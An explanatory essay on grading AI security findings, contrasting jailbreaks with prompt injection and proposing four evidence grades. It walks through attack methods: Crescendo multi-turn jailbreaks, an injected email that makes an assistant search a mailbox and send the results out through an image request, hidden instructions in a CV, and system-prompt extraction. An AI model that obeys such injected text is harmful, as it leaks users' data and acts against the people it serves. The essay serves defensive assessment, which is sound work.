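# Grading AI security findings: from potential jailbreak to confirmed vulnerability, exposure and impact

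## What an AI security finding claims, and what it proves

An AI security finding reports one security problem in a system built on a language model. It consists of a claim about what went wrong, the evidence for that claim, and a severity rating. Companies get findings from their own testers, outside researchers and bug bounties, which are programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. The evidence ranges from a single odd reply to a fully traced theft of data, and either can be rated "critical". Four evidence grades distinguish these cases: potential jailbreak, confirmed vulnerability, confirmed exposure and confirmed impact.

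Take an invented case. A retailer runs a support chatbot on its website. A tester types that she works in the fraud department and needs to see the last customer record, and the chatbot prints a name, a street address, a phone number and an order for a pair of boots. She takes a screenshot and files a report with the title "Customer data breach". At least four things could have happened:

- The model made the record up. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, lists this among the flaws of the technology under the name "AI hallucination": false statements that a model presents as facts.
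- The record is the tester's own. She had logged in with an account of hers, and the software passed her details to the model so that it could help her.
- The record belongs to another customer, and the tester had no right to see it.
- The record belongs to another customer, and somebody who found the same trick a month ago has been ordering goods in that customer's name.

The screenshot would look the same in all four cases, so nobody can tell from it which one occurred. Mixtures are possible too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that models that reveal personal information may attribute it to the wrong person, so the phone number could be real and the name beside it wrong. The same difficulty arises in real cases. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a researcher's own account of a report about ChatGPT, calls it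 the "hallucination–breach ambiguity" problem. The screenshot establishes only that the chatbot produced this text once, after this request.

### Models, applications and agents

A language model takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it only produces text and has no access to anybody's order history. The retailer's chatbot is an application, meaning the software around the model that assembles its input and handles its output, for example by showing it on a web page. The input, or prompt, usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and may carry more trust than the text that follows. The retailer's system prompt might include instructions to be polite, to talk only about orders and never to reveal another customer's details. The customer's message comes next, perhaps with some records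 from a database.

The rule that one customer may not read another's record is a security boundary, a limit the system should enforce on what a party may read or do. A sentence in a system prompt is a poor way to enforce it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data inside a prompt, because they only ever predict the next token. A dependable control would be in the application's ordinary code, which could give the model only the logged-in customer's record. If the retailer correctly built its chatbot that way, the model never received a stranger's record from the database, and the boots are probably invented or the tester's own.

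Some findings report a leaked system prompt as an exposed secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those prompts itself. NIST, however, observes that companies can regard their prompts as commercial secrets, and that the techniques for extracting them also work on documents and database rows in the same input. How much such a finding matters therefore depends on what the prompt contained and whether the operator had any reason to protect it.

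An agent is an application that lets a model act. In the loop NIST describes, the software prompts the model, works out from the output which tool to call and with what inputs, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. The tools might search a mailbox, run code or issue a refund. A plain chatbot's bad output is text on a screen, but an agent may already have acted on its bad output, for example by sending money. Kumari makes the same point about jailbreaks in *Explained*. A successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data, and the consequences depend on the model's access and the safeguards around it.

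### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Microsoft's examples range from a chatbot that talks like a pirate to detailed instructions for illegal activities. Microsoft's researchers found a family of jailbreaks that they named Crescendo. The user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps, building on the model's earlier answers, usually in fewer than ten turns. These attacks defeat content filtering, but Microsoft said they posed no direct threat to other users' privacy or to the security of the system itself. The attacker is the user, and if anyone is harmed, it is generally someone outside the conversation against whom the user later uses the output.

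Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that make it act against the intent of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions and the operator is the target. NIST lists several aims: extracting the system prompt, revealing private information that the application supplied to the model, or, if the model controls tools, getting the system to run the attacker's database queries. The message about the fraud department is an attempt at direct prompt injection.

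In the indirect form, the instructions arrive in content that the model reads, and the person who wrote them may never use the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, when, they wrote, people assumed that the user prompted the model directly. They planted instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the method worked against Bing's chat service, against code-completion tools and against test applications they had built. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

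Microsoft describes a more harmful example. An attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the recipient asks an assistant to summarize it. The email's text enters the prompt, and the assistant follows the instructions. It uses the recipient's credentials to search their mailbox for messages with subjects such as "Password Reset", then fetches an image from a web address the attacker controls. The image request sends the contents of those messages to the attacker. NIST says that the primary user is the victim in many indirect attacks. An indirect injection attacks another user through the model, whereas a jailbreaking user attacks the safeguards, and this difference matters most for grading.

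Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a well-known list of risks from a community of software security practitioners, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) that developers who equate the two will ignore prompt injection, because they don't think it's their problem if a model embarrasses its vendor by giving someone a recipe for napalm. In an entry in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, he also criticizes an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for conflating them. The 2025 edition defines jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as two kinds of "direct prompting attack".

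Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and an attacker can put a jailbreak inside a poisoned document. Willison's distinction between them is still the more useful one for judging a report, because it requires the reader to ask who supplied the text and who could be harmed by it. Readers can't tell either from a headline such as "prompt injection in a shopping assistant".

### Why ordinary software flaws were easier to judge

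Testers of conventional software face these ambiguities in a milder form. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. If a customer's row comes back, it came from a table, because a database does not make up plausible rows. The tester can send the same input again and will normally get the same row. The website connects to the database through an account with fixed permissions, so an administrator can largely determine the flaw's reach by looking them up.

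All of this is less certain with a language model. The model may have invented the output, and the behaviour may not recur because, as simonw explains, these systems do not do exactly the same thing every time. The consequences depend on which tools the application has connected and what its surrounding code permits, so they can differ between two products that run the same model. The difference from conventional software is one of degree, since some conventional flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally, and many databases are full of test records that look like real people's data.

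A bare demonstration of prompt injection is also less informative than one of SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which are database requests written so that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. If a tester finds SQL injection, somebody made a mistake. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in that way, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. If he is right, a tester who shows only that a model followed an instruction it should have ignored has shown something true of language models generally, and the new information is in what the instruction then achieved.

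### The four evidence grades

An evidence grade records how much somebody has proved about a finding. The table applies each grade to the retailer's chatbot.

| Evidence grade | What somebody has shown | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Potential jailbreak | Safeguards gave way in a test, but no crossing of a security boundary has come to light | The screenshot, if the chatbot should have refused the request |
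| Confirmed vulnerability | A repeatable demonstration, on the real system or a faithful copy, that an attacker can cross a security boundary | From one test account, the tester repeatedly makes the chatbot print the record of a second test account |
| Confirmed exposure | Real protected data reached a party not entitled to it | The retailer's logs show that the application fetched a real customer's record and sent it to the tester |
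| Confirmed impact | An organisation or a person suffered a consequence, such as loss, outage, altered records or a legal duty | Somebody used the record to order goods at the customer's expense |

The four grades are a synthesis of existing practice, not an official scale. The distinctions behind them appear in companies' rules for accepting or rejecting reports. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's bug bounty page on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, excluded jailbreaks and cases in which the model only pretends to reveal secrets. Problems with the content of a model's replies qualified only if they had an additional, "directly verifiable" security impact on a covered service. A separate OpenAI safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks, and it redirects to the company's security programme any reports of users reaching data or functions beyond their permissions.

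The grades in the table measure different things, so a finding can earn a higher grade without meeting the ones below it. A potential jailbreak concerns what a model will produce despite its safeguards. A confirmed vulnerability means an attacker can cross a boundary between parties, exposure means somebody's data actually crossed it, and impact means someone was worse off. If an assistant follows instructions in a poisoned email to forward mail, a good demonstration makes that a confirmed vulnerability without a jailbreak, since forwarding mail is the assistant's job and there may have been no refusal to overcome. An agent that deletes a user's files on a stranger's instructions has caused impact without exposing any data.

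A jailbreak that reliably produces working attack tools may be more dangerous than most leaks, yet never be graded as more than a potential jailbreak, because it has not broken any boundary inside the system. "Potential" refers to the security breach that might follow, so the grade can apply even when the safeguards have certainly been bypassed.

### Evidence and severity

Severity is how bad the consequences of a finding are, or would be if the claim is true. Severity and the amount of proof can change independently. In the retailer's case, the severity of the claim stays the same while the tester collects evidence, because a chatbot that hands out customers' addresses on request is a serious problem whether or not she has shown that this one does.

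Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes an example in which the severity changes but the evidence does not. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker a great deal. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output gives an attacker nothing new, and its rating falls to the bottom of the scale. Such scales, including the first version of one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rate what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, so a high score is not evidence that data leaked.

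The severity assigned to a whole class of flaws can also exceed the evidence for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, although there are few recorded incidents relative to how much practitioners fear it. For sensitive information disclosure, fear and incidents match closely. The ranking may still be right. simonw lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. These quick fixes may partly explain why so few incidents are on record, though unnoticed attacks would produce the same thin record.

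A finding can therefore be critical if true and still unproved, and a team that can give it only one label will mishandle it. If the retailer marks the screenshot "critical", its lawyers may start drafting letters to customers about a person who does not exist. If it marks the screenshot "low" because nobody has proved anything, the report may sit in a queue while a real leak continues. Recording the two judgements separately (critical if true, potential jailbreak on the evidence so far) makes it fairly obvious that somebody should check the logs that same day, before anyone tells customers there has been a breach.

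## Potential jailbreak: what a bypassed safeguard shows on its own

The lowest of the four grades covers findings in which safeguards failed and nothing else has been found. Suppose a developer forbids its model to write malware, and a tester gets the model to write some. She has proved that this version of the model produced this output from this input at least once, and that the safeguards failed to prevent it.

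The bypass alone doesn't show whether the resulting malware runs, how many attempts it took to get it, whether the same approach works on other forbidden requests, or whether an equivalent program is easy to find online. No data has passed from one party to another, and a bug bounty such as OpenAI's rejects reports that show nothing further.

The claim that "the safeguards failed" is imprecise, because large developers use several at once. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. It also analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. An output that reaches the tester has got past the training and the classifiers, but the later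 analysis might still have caught a real attacker.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that lets fewer harmful ones get through. A tester can therefore bypass a classifier and obtain something Anthropic would hardly have minded providing, which Anthropic counts as a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The phrase "safeguards bypassed" alone could describe any of these three.

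### Does every model have a jailbreak?

If every model has some jailbreak, finding one in a particular model reveals little about that model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested 10,000 jailbreak prompts, a new set of classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. About 440 of the prompts still worked, so someone could have found a single working prompt with or without the classifiers.

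Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, has offered a mathematical proof that all guardrails are limited in principle. He set it out in a manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026. NIST's news release about the work, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, explains the implication:  for any set of rules a developer gives an AI system, some prompt can defeat it, and an attacker only has to find that prompt.

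The manuscript's method comes from Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. In its argument, x is a prompt that a policy blocks, n is a whole number, and T is the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. If the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, T must be true of all but finitely many of them.
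2. Suppose that a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm T for even one blocked prompt. Somebody could then write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first confirmed case and outputs that x.
3. The only part of the search program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. The program's length is therefore about c + log₂ n, where c is a constant, and for large n this is far smaller than n.
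4. A program shorter than n bits has now output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T, even though T is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the argument. The truth that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The proof also takes every x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem holds even for a guardrail that refuses every prompt and so lets none through.

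The first step, which argues that there are infinitely many blocked prompts, also has a weakness. The manuscript takes the longest blocked prompt, makes it longer, and puts the result in the same set because it is still adversarial. But the manuscript defines that set as the prompts the policy blocks, and the longer prompt could be adversarial and still get past the policy, which would make it a jailbreak.

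Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of verdicts could exist in principle. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case using the same statement about program length, and the same gap remains. But he is right that nobody has the resources to check every prompt a modern model accepts, and this is the obstacle in practice.

A useful guardrail must allow safe requests as well as block harmful ones. Two works from November 2026 examine whether a guardrail can do both perfectly for agents that write and run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous program behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and only those. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates why with a program that searches for an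 even number that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled, so no guardrail can currently certify it as safe.

These results give a sounder basis for a claim about guardrails, but they are modest. Pérez-Acle describes his theorems as worst-case statements that give no probability of harm. In his simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was adversarial, not typical. A time limit makes every rule checkable, though the checker may need nearly the whole limit. The theorems apply only loosely to jailbreaks because they concern programs and precisely stated rules, whereas a chatbot's filter has to judge whether a request in ordinary language is harmful.

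The belief that every current model has a jailbreak therefore rests mainly on experience. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find universal ones eventually. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it makes the company's failures look normal. The view is still probably correct, given how many jailbreak techniques researchers have published.

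Vassilev's practical advice still holds despite the problem with his proof. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continually updating defenses, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. In NIST's release, he says the aim is to reach a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". By that standard, the existence of a jailbreak matters less than the resources needed to find it.

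### Cost, gain and breadth

Measurements of that price vary widely. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published a comparison of four leading models, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built tools to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, in domains that included biological weapons and cybersecurity. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

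| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two figures are lower bounds, and they hold only for this fairly basic method. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to assist with cyberattacks. Both Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore have universal jailbreaks, although the same search cost at least 200 times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. To make such differences clear, a report should include the number of attempts, their cost, and how much skill or special access the tester needed.

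The second thing to state is the gain, or how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools already available, including other AI models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models available, since someone refused by one model can try another. An expensive jailbreak of a well-guarded model adds little if an equally skilled model gives the same answer for $58 worth of effort, but it adds a great deal if the well-guarded model can do something no other model can.

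Breadth is the range of forbidden tasks on which the technique works. FAR.AI's threshold is one way to make this precise, and a report that uses the word "universal" should state its own threshold. Testers separately measure the reproduction rate, which is how often a single request succeeds when repeated.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led to a commercial model being withdrawn for more than two weeks, and the people involved had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and has fewer safeguards.

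Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed them with US officials, as part of a wider concern about what frontier models can do.

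At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic published its answer the same day. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially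 halt new releases.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. On 30 June it reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic said it had nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

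The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* for the German broadcaster DW, confirmed that the government had lifted the controls and reported that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was judging its own product while that product was off the market. Its two versions differ slightly. The company mentioned minor vulnerabilities but no exploit code in its 12 June statement, then mentioned the code in its 30 June post. It may have seen less of the evidence at first.

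A more serious limit is that the comparison with other models shows only that the flaws Amazon reported were easy to find. It does not show whether the same technique could have uncovered harder ones in other software, which is what an attacker would care about. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no test on harder targets.

Outside reviewers filled only part of this gap. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That opinion is secondhand and concerns the safeguards as a whole. FAR.AI's result is more independent, but it appeared four weeks after the model's return and counted only universal jailbreaks, so it cannot establish how serious a narrow jailbreak was in early June.

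The government was also in a political dispute with Anthropic. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named the company a supply-chain risk, and that senior officials had clashed with it over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because the directive gave no details, it is hard to say how much the finding influenced the decision.

On the public evidence, the finding was only a potential jailbreak. Nobody showed that an attacker had crossed a security boundary or reached anyone's data. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same thing and that the jailbreak worked on little else, though a government could reasonably have disputed either point. Anthropic also acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

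### Rating a jailbreak when no data has leaked

In July 2026, Anthropic published a first attempt at such a standard, the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework as a rough analogue of CVSS, the usual scoring system for conventional software flaws. CJS and the Forum's framework both use four dimensions and are very similar.

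| Dimension | CJS, as Anthropic drafted it | Forum's framework, according to Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0: nothing beyond the tools attackers already have. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | 0: no improvement on existing models and tools. 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: many targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, with no redesign |
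| Ease of use | Low: needs skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: a knowledgeable person must steer it. 3: a novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score: already public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

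An assessor using CJS scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0, "Informational". Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines the level, up to CJS-4, "Critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if they think the calculation understates the danger but may never lower. One reason to raise it is a single output that is alarming in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that no fix will be available in the near term or that the jailbreak could be combined with other open findings.

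Amazon's finding would be graded CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale's first question is the one Anthropic raised in its own defence in June, so the company has proposed a standard by which it would have won the argument. The question is still sensible, but the answer now depends heavily on who chooses the comparison tools and which tasks they run.

A CJS level also depends on the date, since the Log4Shell jailbreak drops to CJS-0 once every scanner can find the flaw. Each level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the assessor compared. The discoverability score can rise over time even if the model doesn't change. It is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret and rises to the maximum if somebody posts it online.

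The Forum measures severity by gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the two results into a rating from low to critical. Gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new cannot rate highly, however easy it is to use. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak would score zero unless it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies and the usual security ratings.

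On the gain dimension, the lowest score refers to what other tools can do, while the highest refers to what the same model could do without its safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model therefore seems to qualify for both scores. The comparison with other tools presumably takes precedence, since the framework is meant to disregard jailbreaks that add nothing.

Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found the document "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that the company helped write the draft.

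0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* produces a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT (retargetability) is the share of forbidden subjects to which an attacker can redirect the technique. FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 0.8. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95.

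The JEF score depends on the list of models. 0DIN says it caps the number of models at 31 in its own scoring. If the technique in the example affected the same seven models out of 31, the score would fall to about 6.2, so a JEF score means little without the list. 0DIN also rejects any technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it has found them too willing to break content rules. In effect, it treats the existence of a jailbreak in those models as uninformative.

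JEF doesn't account for what the attacker gains or how much effort the attack takes. Fidelity measures whether the output is detailed and correct, not whether the attacker needed a model to get it. One of 0DIN's test subjects is copyrighted text, where a perfect result gives the attacker a passage from a book that is already on sale. A technique that broke every model on every subject with flawless output would score 10 even if all of that output was already publicly available, while a scale based on gain would score it zero. JEF is more useful for comparing techniques across the industry, and the other two are better suited to a developer deciding how quickly to respond.

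### When proof of harm would come too late

The main objection to grading jailbreaks by evidence is that, for some of them, developers shouldn't wait for confirmed harm. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the victims would be outside the system. The developer's logs would show a user receiving text, and the harm could occur without a breach of any security boundary inside the application, so proof of impact would come only after the attack.

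AI Frontiers argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk domains, and reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive operations. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, found in tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

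The way developers decide on safeguards strengthens the objection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes frameworks under which a developer adds safeguards when its model has reached a capability threshold and "could enable serious harm without them". If the developer judged that correctly, a full bypass that takes little effort is urgent even without a victim, because it returns the model to a condition that the developer considered too dangerous to release.

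The objection is right about urgency, since a developer may have good reason to act within hours on a jailbreak at the lowest grade. It does not defeat the evidence grades, because they do not set the order in which a team deals with its findings. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions. That works badly for misuse if people count only consequences that have already happened.

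Anthropic's own plans do not keep potential jailbreaks separate from confirmed impact. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming the severity, but its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The CJS draft is better on this point because its highest score for gain requires severe consequences "if misused", whether or not anyone has misused the output.

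But the objection does not make the existence of a jailbreak informative on its own, even in a dangerous field. Amazon's finding also concerned cybersecurity, and whether it deserved an emergency response depended on what the technique could add to an attacker's abilities. An assessor can test this fairly quickly in cybersecurity by giving other models the same task. It is harder to test in biology, because CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cyber jailbreaks, and comparing two models' answers does not show whether a reader could carry out the work in a laboratory. Uncertainty about an attacker's gain may therefore last longest where the possible harm is greatest, which is a reason to take precautions before measurement is complete.

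Some precautions disrupt legitimate use far more than others. In the Fable 5 case, the new classifier stopped the reported technique almost completely but caused more mistaken refusals for programmers. The suspension also stopped the technique, but it cut off every user, including people who were using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

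## Confirmed vulnerability: when a security boundary has been crossed

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 stayed at the lowest grade because nobody had shown an attacker crossing a boundary. A finding becomes a confirmed vulnerability when it meets three conditions:

1. The report names the boundary, which means saying which party should not be able to read or do what.
2. The attacker gets something across that boundary to which he had no right. This can be information or the power to act, for example to send mail from somebody else's account or to take a service away from its other users.
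3. Other people can repeat the demonstration, on the real system or on a faithful copy of it.

A tester who owns both the attacker's and the victim's accounts can meet all three conditions without accessing anyone else's data or harming a real customer. A careful tester will set up the test this way.

A model can invent the same plausible record repeatedly, so repetition does not prove that the record is real. In the retailer's case, the tester could add an odd delivery note, such as "leave it with the beekeeper", to an order in her second account. If the chatbot then mentions the beekeeper while she is logged in to her first account, the record almost certainly came from the database.

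### Four hard cases

A tester who can get a chatbot to write malware in her own session whenever she wants meets only the third condition. The developer's rule covers what the model may say to anyone, and the output doesn't contain anyone's data or use anyone's permissions. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the company's severity rules for AI, put cases out of scope for this reason if only the attacker sees the manipulated response.

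The own-session case is harder to classify when a developer reserves a capability for certain customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A user who tricks the account system into giving her Mythos 5 has crossed a security boundary, because the company decides which customers may use that model. A user who jailbreaks Fable 5 into doing the same work has arguably obtained the same thing. The jailbreak should probably count only as a potential jailbreak, since it defeats a judgement about the content of a request but doesn't change her account's permissions. This distinction is partly a convention, and someone who cares mostly about the output may find it artificial.

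Microsoft has changed its position on leaked system prompts. Its original announcement listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. Under its current rules, Microsoft does not consider extracting a service's system prompt a vulnerability. Extracting another user's input still counts, and is rated "Important" if the input is confidential. The distinction makes sense, because the other user never agreed to share their message, while the developer chose to put the system prompt into a model that strangers can question. However, if a system prompt contains a working password, extracting it is a vulnerability if the password gives the tester access she should not have, and the severity depends on what she can reach.

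An injected email that makes an assistant send out the contents of a mailbox is the easiest of the four to grade. Anyone may email a person, but that gives the sender no right to read the person's other mail. If a tester sends the email from one test account to another and the second account's assistant sends back the contents of its inbox, she has shown both that a boundary was crossed and what an attacker would gain. Her report needs the text of the email, the date, the product's settings and any actions the recipient took, so that others can repeat the test.

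The last case is a flaw that a tester has shown only on a bare model, without the product around it. Information Security Buzz reports that SPLX, an AI security start-up, ran more than 1,000 adversarial prompts against two OpenAI models that are now old. Against GPT-5, 89 per cent of the attacks succeeded with no system prompt and 43 per cent with a basic one. Against GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 71 per cent with no system prompt to 19 per cent with a basic one and 3 per cent in a hardened version. SPLX sells protection and so has an interest in showing that it helps, but differences this large make it unsafe to assume that a result from the bare model holds for the product. The finding stays at the lower grade until a tester repeats the attack in the product, or in a copy with the same system prompt, filters, tools and permissions.

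A clean result on the bare model doesn't show that the product is secure either, because some attacks depend on faults in the surrounding software. SearchLeak, described below, relied on two such faults.

### How four companies draw the line

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. The flaw is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any action by the user. It is Important if the same attack requires the user to click something. Microsoft assigns no severity if the attacker can only influence the model's output. It assesses content problems separately, as in or out of scope, and mainly for finished services. One content category covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that goes beyond what is readily available to the public. Microsoft describes its severity table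 as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

The original announcement was broader on one point. An injected instruction could count as a vulnerability if it made the model perform a completely different task, and Microsoft gave manipulated output a higher severity if other users saw it or it fed into decisions about them. The current table requires a "specific security impact". The applicant who hides an instruction in a CV would have fitted the older wording well, but under the newer wording he may only have influenced some output. By the three conditions, his trick is a vulnerability if the model's verdict automatically books the interview, because he has then exercised a power that belonged to the recruiter. If a recruiter reads the verdict and decides, it is much less clear whether the trick is a vulnerability.

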